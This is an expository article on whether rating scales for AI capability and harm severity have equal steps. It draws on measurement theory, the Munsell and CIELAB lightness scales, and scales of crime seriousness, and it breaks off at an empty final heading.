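# Evenly spaced scales for rating AI capability and the severity of AI harm

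## What it means for a scale to be evenly spaced

A rating scale sorts cases into numbered levels, and it is evenly spaced if every step from one level to the next represents the same increase in what the scale measures. People who evaluate artificial intelligence use rating scales for how capable a system is or how severe a harm is. They average the ratings across raters, subtract last year's from this year's and plot them against time. Each of these operations treats the step from level 1 to level 2 as the same size as the step from level 2 to level 3, but often nobody has checked whether it is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks (standardised tests, here of whether an AI system does harm). Only 36 grade harm by severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The paper adds that it often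 remains unclear whether neighbouring levels mark comparable increments of harm.

The spacing between levels can change which of two risks comes out worse, even when the ratings and the order of the levels stay the same. In an invented example, risk A always produces a harm of level 2, while risk B produces a harm of level 1 half the time and of level 3 the other half. If the levels count as 1, 2 and 3, both risks average 2. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, A averages 10 and B averages 50.5, so B is about five times as bad. If they count as 1, 10 and 11, A averages 10 and B averages 6, so A is worse.

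Write $v_1, v_2, v_3$ for the numbers attached to the three levels. Then B's average minus A's average is

$$\frac{v_1+v_3}{2}-v_2=\frac{(v_3-v_2)-(v_2-v_1)}{2}.$$

So the comparison depends entirely on the scale's spacing, which is the sizes of the gaps between neighbouring levels. B is worse if the upper gap is larger than the lower one, and A is worse if it is smaller.

### Scale types and what they support

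The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts scales by how freely one can renumber them without losing information.

An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels but not the size of the gaps between them. One can renumber the levels in any way that keeps their order, such as changing 1, 2, 3 to 1, 10, 100. On an interval scale, equal differences in number mean equal differences in the thing rated, so one can change only the unit and the zero, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale is an interval scale with a true zero, so one can change only the unit.

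Stevens's criterion is that a statistic should still hold after any renumbering the scale allows. The case at the median stays there under any renumbering that preserves order, but the case at the mean generally stays there only if the renumbering is linear.

| Scale | Allowed renumbering | Statements that survive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function | "worse than"; medians and percentiles | hardness of minerals |
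| Interval | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | also comparisons of averages, and "this gain was double that one" | Centigrade temperature |
| Ratio | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | also "twice as capable" | length, number of people |

Claims about the rate of progress need at least an interval scale. Suppose an AI system reaches the first level of a scale one year, the second level the next year and the third the year after. If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, its progress is steady. If they are numbered 1, 10 and 100, the second gain is ten times the first, and if they are numbered 1, 10 and 11, progress has almost stopped. An ordinal scale allows all three numberings because it fixes only the order of the levels. Luce and Narens (1981) show more generally that on an ordinal scale even the derivative of a quantity changes with the numbering, and they judge such scales far too weak to be useful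 for measurement.

To say that one AI system is "twice as capable" as another, we need a scale with a non-arbitrary zero as well as even steps. A temperature of 20 °C is double 10 °C as a number, but the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. Ratios between capability scores are also meaningless if the zero is arbitrary, even if the steps are equal.

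Some averages of ordinal ratings are still useful. If one risk is at least as severe as another at every percentile, its average will be at least as high under any increasing renumbering. When the two distributions cross, as those of A and B do, which average is higher can depend on the numbering. Stevens called means and standard deviations on ordinal scales "illegal", but granted them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they so often lead to fruitful results. He said that they are in error to the extent that successive intervals are unequal. By the formula above, an evaluator who numbers the levels 1, 2, 3 and reports a tie between A and B is wrong by half the difference between the true gaps.

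### Equal to a judge, equal in a count

The designer of a scale must also choose what its steps should be equal in. If the three levels stand for harms that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, the steps are 90 and 900 deaths, yet a rater may well feel that the harm gets worse by the same amount each time. If the levels instead stand for 100, 200 and 300 deaths, the steps are equal in deaths, but the same rater may find the second step smaller than the first. Either scale can fairly be called even, the first in the rater's judgement and the second in deaths.

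A scale is perceptually uniform if its steps look equal to the people judging. It is logarithmically spaced if each level multiplies an underlying quantity by the same factor, as in the series 10, 100, 1,000. People often associate the two because of a nineteenth-century theory. Weber's law holds that the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can notice is a constant fraction of its current strength. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation, treated these just noticeable steps as equal units of sensation. If each step multiplies the strength by $1+k$, then $n$ steps multiply it by $(1+k)^n$, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the strength.

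In this argument, Fechner simply assumed that his just noticeable steps were all equally large, as Luce and Suppes point out in *Representational Measurement Theory*. Weber's law is also a fair approximation only in some cases, such as the loudness of white noise well above the threshold of hearing. Logarithmic spacing therefore does not guarantee that the steps look equal, and somebody has to ask the judges. The makers of lightness scales for colours did this. Expert ratings of AI harm can rely on judgement, counts or a mixture of the two.

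The kind of even spacing an evaluator needs depends on what the average is for. Suppose levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths. Risk A always kills 100 people, while risk B is equally likely to kill 10 or 1,000. Both have an average level of 2, but A kills 100 people on average and B kills 505. A regulator who wants fewer deaths therefore has to compare the death counts. If the average is meant to reflect how severe people consider the harms, averaging the level numbers is defensible, provided those people consider the steps between levels equal.

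### A test for judged gaps

Equal steps are straightforward for counted quantities such as deaths, because a difference of 90 deaths is the same size anywhere on the scale. When steps are judged rather than counted, we need a test of whether they are equal, and measurement theory provides one.

A ruler is an evenly spaced scale that can be made by laying identical short rods end to end and marking each join. The marks form a standard sequence, which is a row of objects with equal gaps between neighbours. Luce and Suppes give the example of the centimetre marks on a ruler. This is easy for length because rods can be physically joined. The physicist Norman Campbell argued in the first half of the twentieth century that measurement always rests on some such joining operation and that psychology has none. By that argument, the severity of harm could not be measured either, because there is no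 way to physically join a fraud and a poisoning and read off their total severity.

The answer to Campbell fills much of *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published in 1971. One of its methods works with comparisons between gaps. A rater never has to produce a number. The rater only has to say whether the step from case $a$ up to case $b$ is at least as large as the step from $a'$ up to $b'$. Writing $ab$ for the first of these gaps, the judgements must then pass this test:

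$$\text{if } ab \ge a'b' \text{ and } bc \ge b'c', \text{ then } ac \ge a'c'.$$

Suppose a rater compares three data leaks with three power cuts, each set ordered from mild to grave. The rater judges the step from the first leak to the second to be at least as large as the step from the first power cut to the second, and says the same of the steps from second to third. If the rater then judges the whole span from first to third to be smaller for the leaks than for the power cuts, no set of numbers can fit all three judgements, because the first two together imply that the leaks' span is at least as large. Such a rater may still have a good sense of which leak is worse, but the gaps they report do not add up as amounts would.

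The test is necessary but not sufficient. The rater must also be able to rank any two gaps consistently by size. It helps a great deal if the set of cases includes a row of equally spaced ones. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, work this out for a finite set of stimuli, chosen so that any two neighbours differ by the same judged amount. They stress that the method needs no underlying physical scale, so a listener could in principle pick out evenly spaced tones without anyone measuring a frequency.

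If the judgements pass the test, any two numberings that fit them are related by $x' = ax + b$, with $a$ positive, so the numbers are fixed up to the choice of zero and unit. In the equally spaced row, for example, if the lowest tone is 0 and the next is 1, the third must be 2 and the fourth 3, because all neighbouring gaps are equal. The listener's comparisons of gaps therefore justify treating the numbers as an interval scale.

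Suppes and Zinnes report a proof that, when a finite set of cases need not be evenly spaced, no simple finite list of such conditions can determine whether fitting numbers exist. Even when they do exist, two sets of fitting numbers may space the cases differently.

Once the row exists, a new tone can be measured by finding the two neighbours it falls between, and a row with smaller steps locates it more precisely. On a severity scale, the row would consist of anchors, which are points fixed by a description, a quantity or an example. Raters place the other points relative to these anchors. An anchor that is a concrete case with an agreed position is a reference example, and raters can compare new cases with it.

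Most of this work has yet to be done for AI. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) proposes building on the same tradition and describes how one might map the relation "is at least as capable as" between AI systems onto the relation ≥ between numbers. That relation alone yields an ordinal scale. To get equal steps, evaluators would also have to compare gaps in capability, and it is not obvious that they could do so reliably.

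### Michell's objection

An attribute can have a more and a less without its differences having any size. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, the psychologist Joel Michell (1997) argues that whether an attribute is a quantity is therefore an empirical question, which scientists have to investigate before they design instruments to measure it. He thinks psychologists have mostly skipped this step, and he blames a definition that Stevens made popular, on which measurement is just the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. Of 44 books in one university's psychology library that defined measurement, 39 used some version of this definition, and none came close to the one used in physics, where to measure is to find the ratio of a magnitude to a unit. Michell exempts Luce, Suppes and their associates from this criticism.

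The objection is still current. In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) asks what justifies the assumption that "agree", scored 4, reflects more of anything than "disagree", scored 2. The same question applies to a rubric (the written level descriptions and examples that a rater uses) whose writers simply numbered the descriptions from 1 to 5.

The pragmatic reply, which Stevens hinted at, is that ratings treated as numbers often predict things, so people may go on using them. Uher accepts that such ratings can be "pragmatic quantifications with predictive power", but denies that they amount to measurement. On the question of spacing, Uher seems to be right. A forecaster who is free to fit any increasing curve will predict just as well from levels numbered 1, 10, 100 as from 1, 2, 3. Successful prediction can therefore show that the order of the levels carries information without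 showing how large the gaps between them are.

A stronger reply is available where there are many right and wrong answers to work with. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, concede much of Michell's case against older test theory but defend models that relate each answer to an underlying ability. The simplest of these uses the logistic curve, which turns the difference between a person's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$ into a probability of success:

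$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The probability follows an S-shaped curve. It is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.88 when ability is two units higher.

Researchers can check such a model against data, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh say that they regularly reject models that fit badly. But the check tests several assumptions together: that the ability is a quantity, that nothing else affects the answers, and that the curve has the right shape. Whether the steps are equal depends on the assumption that the curve is logistic, because researchers could stretch the upper end of the ability scale, bend the curve to match, and get exactly the same predicted probabilities.

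*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a newsletter article on Rasch models, the family this formula belongs to, argues that any proposed measure will fail a strict test of quantity once the data set is large enough, because no behaviour depends on only one trait. If that is right, it is more useful to ask how uneven a scale's steps would have to be to change a conclusion than to require the scale to pass. For risks A and B, any difference between the two gaps would break the tie. But if B reached level 3 nine times in ten, and level 1 otherwise, it would remain the worse risk unless the lower gap were at least nine times the upper one.

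## Equal steps of lightness: the Munsell and CIELAB colour scales

Colour scientists have worked since the nineteenth century on spacing a scale of greys so that its steps look equal. Black and white fix the ends of the scale, and an instrument can measure how much light each grey in between reflects. Researchers can therefore measure how far steps that look equal differ from equal steps in reflected light.

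### Bisection

One of the oldest methods is bisection. An observer picks the grey that appears halfway between a black and a white, then finds the greys halfway between that middle grey and each end. Two rounds give four equal-looking intervals, and three rounds give eight. Unlike magnitude estimation, bisection doesn't require observers to assign numbers to the greys.

In the 1850s, the physicist Joseph Plateau asked eight painters to mix a grey midway between a given black and a given white, and their greys came out nearly the same (Van de Perre, Ryckaert and colleagues, 2019, *Derivation of Brightness Scales Using Partition Scaling*). Plateau introduced the method to find out what stays constant when the illumination changes, according to Heller (2001) in *Bisection with achromatic colors*.

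To see what could stay constant, suppose that the brightness $Q$ of a patch is a power of its luminance $L$ (roughly, the light it sends towards the eye), so that $Q = aL^b$. The patch that looks halfway between two others then has luminance

$$L_{\text{mid}}=\left(\frac{L_1^{\,b}+L_2^{\,b}}{2}\right)^{1/b}.$$

A lamp twice as bright doubles $L_1$ and $L_2$, so the formula gives a midpoint twice as high. The light from the middle grey also doubles, so the same piece of paper stays halfway. It would also stay halfway on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint is $\sqrt{L_1L_2}$.

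The position of the midpoint can distinguish the two. Van de Perre and colleagues used discs on a screen, with anchors of 5 and 175 candelas per square metre. If equal steps in the amount of light looked equal, the disc that looks halfway between the anchors would be at 90. On a logarithmic scale it would be at about 30. With $b$ between 1/3 and 1/2, the range they cite from earlier experiments, it falls between 49 and 60.

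Each midpoint becomes an anchor for the next round, so an error in the first halving shifts every point that depends on it. The order of presentation also matters. In an earlier experiment on loudness, listeners set the midpoint differently depending on whether the tones got louder or quieter. In an improved version of their method, Van de Perre and colleagues had observers make each setting four times, swapping the sides of the anchors and starting the middle disc either dark or bright. They averaged the four settings before the next halving.

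Observers also struggle when the anchors look too alike. In the standard version, fifteen observers set the middle disc outside the two anchors in 2% of tasks over the full range, but in 31% of tasks when the range ran only from 97.7 to 175. All of these errors came after the first halving.

An observer's bisections can also be checked for consistency. After the observer has halved each half of the scale, the grey they judge halfway between the two new points should be the original middle grey. If it is not, their judgments of the gaps are inconsistent in the way that the gap test detects.

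### Munsell's value scale

The best-known scale of greys comes from Albert Munsell, a Boston painter who wanted a notation for teaching colour, particularly to children. He described each colour by its hue, its chroma (how strongly it departs from grey) and its value (its lightness). The value scale runs from 0 for black to 10 for white, although the Munsell company, which he founded, notes that the blacks and whites people usually see are 1 and 9.

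In *History of the Munsell Color System* (1976), Nickerson, who worked for Munsell's company in the 1920s, describes how the scale developed. Munsell patented a photometer, an instrument for measuring light, in 1901 and used it to measure the value of every colour in his 1915 atlas. His diary shows that he knew Fechner's law well. But he also relied on people's eyes, and told American psychologists in 1911 that he had used "a consensus of many individual decisions".

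The United States Bureau of Standards then tested Munsell's samples. Its report, *An Examination of the Munsell Color System* (Priest, Gibson and McNicholas, 1920), discussed the value scale at length, and the first of its five proposals was to standardise that scale. Munsell's son Alexander set up a laboratory that ran long experiments on value and produced 60 closely stepped grey papers. He published a revised value scale with Louise Sloan and I. H. Godlove in 1933.

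In 1937 a committee of the Optical Society of America appointed a subcommittee to review the spacing of the whole Munsell system. Its chairman, Sidney Newhall, reported in 1940 that observers had spent five years estimating by eye the spacing of about 400 samples from the 1929 edition. He treated the samples as a rough framework and used the estimates to find errors in their positions.

The final report of 1943, by Newhall, Nickerson and Deane Judd, became known as the renotation because it gave the colours new coordinates. It revised all three dimensions and smoothed out local irregularities in the painted papers, but the new value scale stayed close to that of 1933. It also defined every position by measured light under a standard lamp, so anyone with the right instrument can find a colour's place on the scale without owning the original papers.

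The greys were easier to space evenly than the colours. Optics & Photonics News' *OSA Instrumental in Development of the Uniform Color Scales* explains that the renotation improved the spacing but that the Munsell system can never be completely uniform, because it arranges hues like spokes around a grey axis. One step of hue therefore covers a larger difference between strong colours than between weak ones.

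Redrawing the chart would not solve the problem either. On a flat surface, a circle $r$ steps from grey is $2\pi r$ steps around. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) illustrates judged colour differences with a circle about $4\pi r$ steps around. No flat chart has room for that many equal steps, so a scale can be even along each dimension and still misrepresent differences that combine two of them.

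### The CIELAB formula

In 1976 the International Commission on Illumination (CIE) introduced CIELAB, a colour space that computes lightness directly from measured light. Its lightness is roughly ten times the Munsell value. If $Y$ is the luminance of a sample and $Y_n$ that of a reference white under the same light, then

$$L^*=116\left(\frac{Y}{Y_n}\right)^{1/3}-16.$$

This holds when $Y/Y_n$ is above about 0.9%. Below that limit, a straight line through zero replaces the curve, which would otherwise give perfect black a lightness of −16.

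The middle of the scale is $L^* = 50$, where $(Y/Y_n)^{1/3} = 66/116 = 0.569$. Cubing this gives $Y/Y_n = 0.184$, so the middle grey reflects about 18% of the light that the white does. Photographers use a card with 18% reflectance as their standard middle grey. A grey that reflects half as much light as the white has a lightness of 76.

| Lightness $L^*$ | Light relative to white | Increase over the row above | Ratio to the row above |
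|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0% | | |
| 40 | 11.3% | 8 points | 3.8 |
| 60 | 28.1% | 17 points | 2.5 |
| 80 | 56.7% | 29 points | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 43 points | 1.8 |

The third column would be constant if each step added the same amount of light, and the last column would be constant if the spacing were logarithmic. The actual spacing is between these two, so an evaluator who assumed either would misplace the middle of the scale.

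### How the background moves the midpoint

The formula uses only the light from the sample and the light from the white, so it ignores the background, even though the same grey looks darker on a white background than on a black one. Scientific American's *The Perception of Neutral Colors* (1963) attributes the lightness of a grey to the ratio between adjacent light intensities. This fits Plateau's result, because changing the lamp preserves those ratios but changing the background alters them.

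Two greys also look further apart when the background is close to them in lightness, an effect known as crispening. A white background enlarges the apparent gaps between light greys, so the grey that observers judge to be midway between black and white is lighter and reflects more light. A black background shifts the midpoint towards black.

A 1967 revision of the Munsell system tried to deal with this by specifying the background. According to BabelColor, it assumes that people view each pair of colours on a grey whose value is close to the average of the two. Each step would then need a different background, which no single printed chart can provide. BabelColor has seen little use of the 1967 tables and still regards the 1943 version as a trusted reference.

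In *Geometry of color perception. Part 1*, Provenzi (2020) revisits a 1974 theoretical derivation of the possible ways to measure distance between colours. Some of these measures assume that colour differences stay the same when the background changes, and Provenzi shows that they are incompatible with crispening. Anyone who claims that a set of greys is evenly spaced therefore has to specify the viewing conditions. Van de Perre and colleagues, for instance, showed their discs on a black background in a dark room.

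### Adding up just noticeable differences

Fechner's method starts from just noticeable steps instead of the two ends of the scale. *Modelling, Measuring and Compensating Color Weak Vision* (2015) describes how to measure one step. An observer changes one colour until it becomes visibly different from a second, fixed colour. By repeating this from each new colour, the experimenter can count the steps between any two greys.

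Fechner's method and bisection may give different results, because in the first, observers judge whether they can see a difference at all, while in bisection they compare differences that they see easily.

The disagreement could be considerable. Suppose Weber's law held exactly between the anchors of 5 and 175, with each just noticeable step adding 1% to the luminance. There would be about 357 steps, and the grey halfway through them would have a luminance of 30. If observers instead chose 49 as the halfway point, there would be about 229 steps below it and 128 above.

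Colour scientists have nevertheless often calculated large colour differences by adding up small ones. Brainard (2022) traces the idea back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century. In its general form, colours are points in a Riemannian space, where the size of a small step may vary from place to place and the distance between two colours is the length of the shortest path between them.

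*An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (2026) points out that colour space still lacks a generally accepted measure of perceived difference. *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* (2026) finds that ordinary straight-line geometry works well for differences near the threshold. It can fail for larger differences, so a colour at equal distances from two others may not look equally similar to both.

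### Large differences and the sum of small ones

Adding up small steps commits one to a specific prediction. If $B$ lies on the shortest path from $A$ to $C$, the differences from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$ must add up to the difference from $A$ to $C$. In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that this fails for greys. People judged a large difference to be smaller than the sum of the small differences within it:

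$$\Delta(A,B)+\Delta(B,C)>\Delta(A,C).$$

Colour scientists call this diminishing returns, and Judd described it decades earlier. No Riemannian space can produce it along a shortest path, however much the small steps vary in size.

The experiment showed online participants sets of three colours, called triads. Each triad had a standard colour in the middle and a test colour on either side, and participants chose the test colour that differed more from the standard. Suppose the test colours are 10 and 12 small steps from the standard in one triad, and 40 and 42 in another. If small steps add up, the two extra steps should be equally easy to notice in both triads. With diminishing returns, they should be harder to notice in the second.

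Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, repeated the experiment along two lines of colour, from green to pink and from blue to orange. They chose lines that were likely to be shortest paths, because the small steps along a detour would add up to more than the direct distance in any geometry. The 755 participants each judged 60 triads, giving about 45,300 judgements. On both lines, accuracy fell as the average difference in a triad grew, and models that shrank large differences predicted the answers better.

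Their models assume that judgements are equally noisy at every size of difference. If people were less precise about large differences, accuracy would fall even if the small steps did add up. The triads alone do not rule out this explanation, but *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds* gives some reason to doubt it, noting that judgements do not necessarily become more variable with distance.

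After the 2022 study, Bujack suggested that a single "dampening" function, which shortens long distances, might be enough to correct the old geometry. The 2025 results count against this, because a function that Stark and colleagues fitted to one line of colour did worse at predicting judgements on the other. The shrinkage therefore depends on where the colours lie as well as how far apart they are. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) has since redefined hue, saturation and lightness using a measure of similarity that allows for diminishing returns.

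### What this does to a scale built from small steps

Suppose a rater judges the steps from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to level 3 to have size 1 each, but the whole span from level 1 to level 3 to have size 1.7. No three numbers can reproduce all of these sizes, because the two smaller differences must add up to the largest. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 still rank the gaps correctly by size, so the levels can be evenly spaced, but a difference of two levels looks less than twice as large to the rater as a difference of one.

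Bisection would not reveal the problem if the shrinkage depended only on the size of the gap, because the case that looked equally far from both ends would still be level 2. The two methods could then agree on the position of every level even though the sum of the steps overstated how far apart the ends look.

The consequences are worse when someone compares two scales whose large differences shrink by different amounts, as they seem to on the two lines of colour. Judgements can then fail the gap test, as in the example of the data leaks and power cuts, and comparing only neighbouring cases would not reveal the failure. Evaluators who match two severity scales step by step therefore also need to ask raters to compare the full spans directly.

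## Equal steps of wrongdoing: scales of the seriousness of crimes

No instrument can measure how serious a crime is, so researchers who wanted an evenly spaced scale had to rely on people's judgements. Since the 1920s they have asked people which of two crimes is worse, which of several piles a crime belongs in, and how many times worse one crime is than another. These three kinds of question produce much the same order of crimes but very different spacing between them.

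### Distances from disagreement

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone described an experiment with 266 students at the University of Chicago. He paired each of nineteen offences, from vagrancy to homicide, with every other one, making 171 pairs. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair. If the two seemed equal, they had to guess.

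Thurstone reasoned that a more lopsided vote means a larger gap. To give the gaps sizes, he assumed that the apparent seriousness of an offence varies from judge to judge around an average and follows the bell-shaped normal curve. The difference between two offences then varies in the same way. If $k$ and $a$ are the average seriousness of two offences and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, the share of judges who call the first one worse is

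$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a point $x$ standard deviations above its mean. Thurstone knew the shares and wanted the distances, so he used the formula in reverse. He assumed that $\sigma$ is the same for every pair and made it the unit of the scale.

Suppose 69% of judges call burglary worse than shoplifting, and 84% call assault worse than burglary. These shares correspond to gaps of 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations, so the second gap is twice the first. The gap between shoplifting and assault should then be 1.5, and about 93% of judges should call assault worse than shoplifting. If only 84% do, that gap is 1.0 when measured directly, which is less than the sum of the other two.

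The result also depends on the assumed curve, but only slightly when votes are fairly close. With a logistic curve instead of a normal one, the second gap is 2.1 times the first and the prediction is 92%. The choice of curve matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. A 99% vote implies a gap 4.7 times as large as a 69% vote does on the normal curve, and 5.7 times as large on the logistic curve.

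Thurstone calculated each offence's position from all of its pairs, so he could check the positions against the vote on any single pair. Seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562, a gap of 0.711. If the spreads were equal, 76% of the students should have called seduction worse. Thurstone then estimated a separate spread for each offence, which raised the prediction to 83%. The actual vote was 82%. Other predictions missed by up to 9 percentage points.

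This is decent evidence for the model, since about 36 fitted numbers reproduce 171 votes fairly well. But it also suggests that the spreads were unequal, and Thurstone had assumed equal spreads when he calculated the positions. He considered the calculation "prohibitive and unwieldy" without that assumption. The scale also reversed one of the direct votes, placing rape above homicide although 56% of the students had called homicide worse. Thurstone thought this might be noise, which is possible because 56% is only about two standard errors from an even split.

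The unit of the scale is a measure of disagreement. If everyone agrees that one crime is worse than another, the formula makes the distance between them infinite, even if they all think the difference is slight. Trynes (1993) ran into this problem with 78 New Zealand students and army personnel who compared ten crimes. So many pairs produced extremely lopsided votes that Trynes used a version of the method designed for incomplete data. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students give graded judgements as well as forced choices. A graded judgement can record a small difference even when everyone agrees which crime is worse.

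### Sorting into piles

Thurstone also invented the method of equal-appearing intervals. Trochim's *Thurstone Scaling* calls it the easiest of his three methods to implement. Judges sort statements into a row of piles, typically eleven, and treat the piles as evenly spaced. A statement's position is the median of the piles the judges put it in. If five judges put a statement in piles 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, its position is 7. If they put it in piles 2, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the median is still 7, but the wide spread suggests that they understood the statement differently, so the scale builder discards it. The builder then picks remaining statements whose positions are evenly spaced.

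The even spacing depends on the judges following an instruction. In bisection, an observer compares two gaps directly, but a judge sorting statements may never compare the step from pile 2 to pile 3 with the step from pile 9 to pile 10.

Peter Rossi and colleagues used a similar task in a study published in 1974, in which 200 adults in Baltimore sorted descriptions of crimes into nine slots. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, an agency of the US Department of Justice, reviewed the results in its 1985 report on a national survey of crime severity. Group averages agreed far more closely than individuals' ratings did. The correlation was 0.89 between the average ratings of Black and white residents and 0.94 between those of men and women, but an individual's ratings had an average correlation of only 0.54 with those of the whole sample.

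### Magnitude estimation

Sorting and paired comparison produce scales with an arbitrary zero, so they can't show that one offence is "twice as serious" as another. The criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang wanted a scale that could, and in *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964) they used magnitude estimation, which Stevens had developed for sensations. Raters are told that one offence counts as, say, 10, and then give 20 to an offence that seems twice as serious and 5 to one that seems half as serious. In another version, raters choose their own starting number.

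Sellin and Wolfgang wrote 141 one-sentence descriptions of offences, based on the Philadelphia police's crime code. Students, juvenile court judges and police officers rated them. University of Pennsylvania students then rated a final set of 21, both on an eleven-point category scale and with any numbers they liked.

Researchers usually use the geometric mean to combine magnitude estimates, so that ratings of 10 and 40 average to 20. If one rater uses numbers ten times as large as everyone else's, all the averages grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

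The order of offences by seriousness was similar in other countries, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. A Canadian study of 2,745 students, judges and white-collar workers found correlations above 0.88 between the groups' ratings. In Taiwan, the ratings of male students, police officers and judges had a correlation of 0.95 with Sellin and Wolfgang's.

However, two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still be spaced very differently. Ratings by Tarald Kvålseth's 25 Norwegian students had correlations of 0.90 with Canadian ratings and 0.96 with those of Harvard students. But when he fitted power functions, the exponents were only about 0.6, so where the Norwegian ratings rose tenfold, the others rose about fourfold ($10^{0.6} \approx 4$). The three groups largely agreed on which offences were worse, but not on how many times worse.

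### One death and twenty

The largest study of this kind was the US National Survey of Crime Severity, which began in July 1977. About 60,000 people aged 18 or over each rated 25 offences from a pool of 204. Interviewers told them that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a score of 10. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime* (1984), a score of 20 means the public considers an offence twice as serious as one scored 10. The published scores use a different unit, the seriousness of stealing one dollar, so the bicycle's 10 is not on the same scale.

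Thefts provide a useful check because money can be counted. Stealing property from outside a building scored 1.7 for $10, 3.6 for $100, 6.9 for $1,000 and 10.9 for $10,000. Each tenfold increase in value multiplied the score by 1.6 to 2.1, roughly as a power function predicts. The exponent from $1 to $10,000 is about 0.26, so a theft must be about fifteen times as large to seem twice as serious.

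Deaths raised the scores even more slowly. A fatal stabbing scored 35.7 and a bombing that kills twenty people in a public building scored 72.1, so twenty deaths scored only about twice as high as one. Everyone in the survey rated both crimes, but the crimes differ in more than the number of deaths, so it is better to compare the same act with different outcomes.

| Outcome | Bomb in a public building | Factory waste in a city's water |
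|---|---|---|
| Nobody hurt (bomb); no outcome stated (factory) | 24.5 | 13.0 |
| One person hurt or ill, no treatment needed | 33.0 | 6.9 |
| Twenty people hurt or ill, no treatment needed | 30.5 | 19.7 |
| One death | 43.9 | 19.9 |
| Twenty deaths | 72.1 | 39.1 |

Going from one death to twenty multiplied the score by 1.64 for the bomb and by 1.96 for the factory. The first death added 19.4 points to the score for a bomb that hurts nobody, and the next nineteen added 28.2, or about 1.5 each.

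In the table, a bomb that injures twenty people scored lower than one that injures a single person, and polluted water that makes one person ill scored lower than polluted water with no stated outcome. The Bureau of Justice Statistics suggests that such anomalies may arise because nobody rated all 204 offences. These anomalies make small differences between scores unreliable, but they can hardly explain why scores less than doubled when the number of deaths rose twentyfold.

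Raters may have thought the bomber's intent was much the same either way. They may also have been reluctant to use very large numbers, or may not have responded much to the difference between one and twenty. The scores cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

### Why categories and magnitudes disagree

When researchers plot category ratings against magnitude estimates of the same offences, the curve typically rises steeply among minor offences and flattens among serious ones. The main explanation is that raters tend to put offences in different categories when they can easily tell them apart. As in Weber's law, how easily they can do so depends on the ratio between the two magnitudes, not the difference. If each category covers the same ratio, offences with magnitudes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 could fall in categories 2, 5, 8 and 11, which are evenly spaced.

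A category scale also leaves little room to separate the most serious crimes. In a 1980 study by Gottfredson, Young and Laufer, 159 students at Johns Hopkins University rated crimes with losses of $5 to $10,000 on an eleven-point scale. The equation fitted to their ratings puts a robbery that ends in death at about 10.5 whatever the loss, so a larger loss could add almost nothing to the rating.

Stevens defended magnitude estimates. In a passage that the Bureau of Justice Statistics quotes, he says that scales built from variability or confusion are roughly proportional to the logarithm of magnitude scales. Thurstone's method would therefore evenly space offences with magnitudes of 10, 20 and 40. On Stevens's side of the argument, this is because such scales measure how easily people confuse two offences, not how much more serious one is than the other.

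The choice of scale can reverse which of two gaps is larger. The bomb that kills one person scores 19.4 points above the bomb that hurts nobody, and the bomb that kills twenty scores 28.2 points above the bomb that kills one, so the second gap is larger in points. In ratios, the first gap is larger, at 1.79 against 1.64, so it would also be larger on a logarithmic scale. As with the invented risks A and B, such a reversal can change which of two averages is higher.

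Critics of magnitude estimation doubt that people's numbers are proportional to what they feel. To test this, researchers at Stony Brook had forty undergraduates judge thirty crimes twice, once by typing numbers and once by drawing lines. The two sets of responses correlated at 0.98, and the exponent relating them, after a correction for bias, was also 0.98, close to the expected value of 1. In three further experiments the exponent was 1.03, 1.03 and 1.18.

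This is good evidence that the students used numbers and lines consistently, but it does not establish that either was proportional to seriousness, because both could distort it in the same way. Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1991), in *Measuring Crime Seriousness*, also consider these laboratory studies irrelevant to whether the national survey's method worked. They argue that some of the survey's results could mean that as many as a quarter of respondents failed to make magnitude estimates. If so, it is doubtful that a crime with twice the average score was judged twice as serious, even if the students could judge ratios.

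Category scales can make groups look more alike than they are. Robert Figlio (1975) compared students with adult prisoners and young offenders, 933 people in all. On an eleven-point scale, the groups spaced offences similarly. When they could choose any number, they still agreed on the order but less on the distances. Since an eleven-point scale gives everyone the same range, some of the agreement on spacing may come from the scale.

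Raters may also perceive only one relation between two offences, and report it as a difference when they rate in categories and as a ratio when they choose their own numbers. If so, neither set of ratings could establish which spacing is right. The most direct approach is to ask raters which of two gaps is larger and apply the gap test, though the instructions would have to make clear that "larger" refers to a difference rather than a ratio.

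### Adding up crimes

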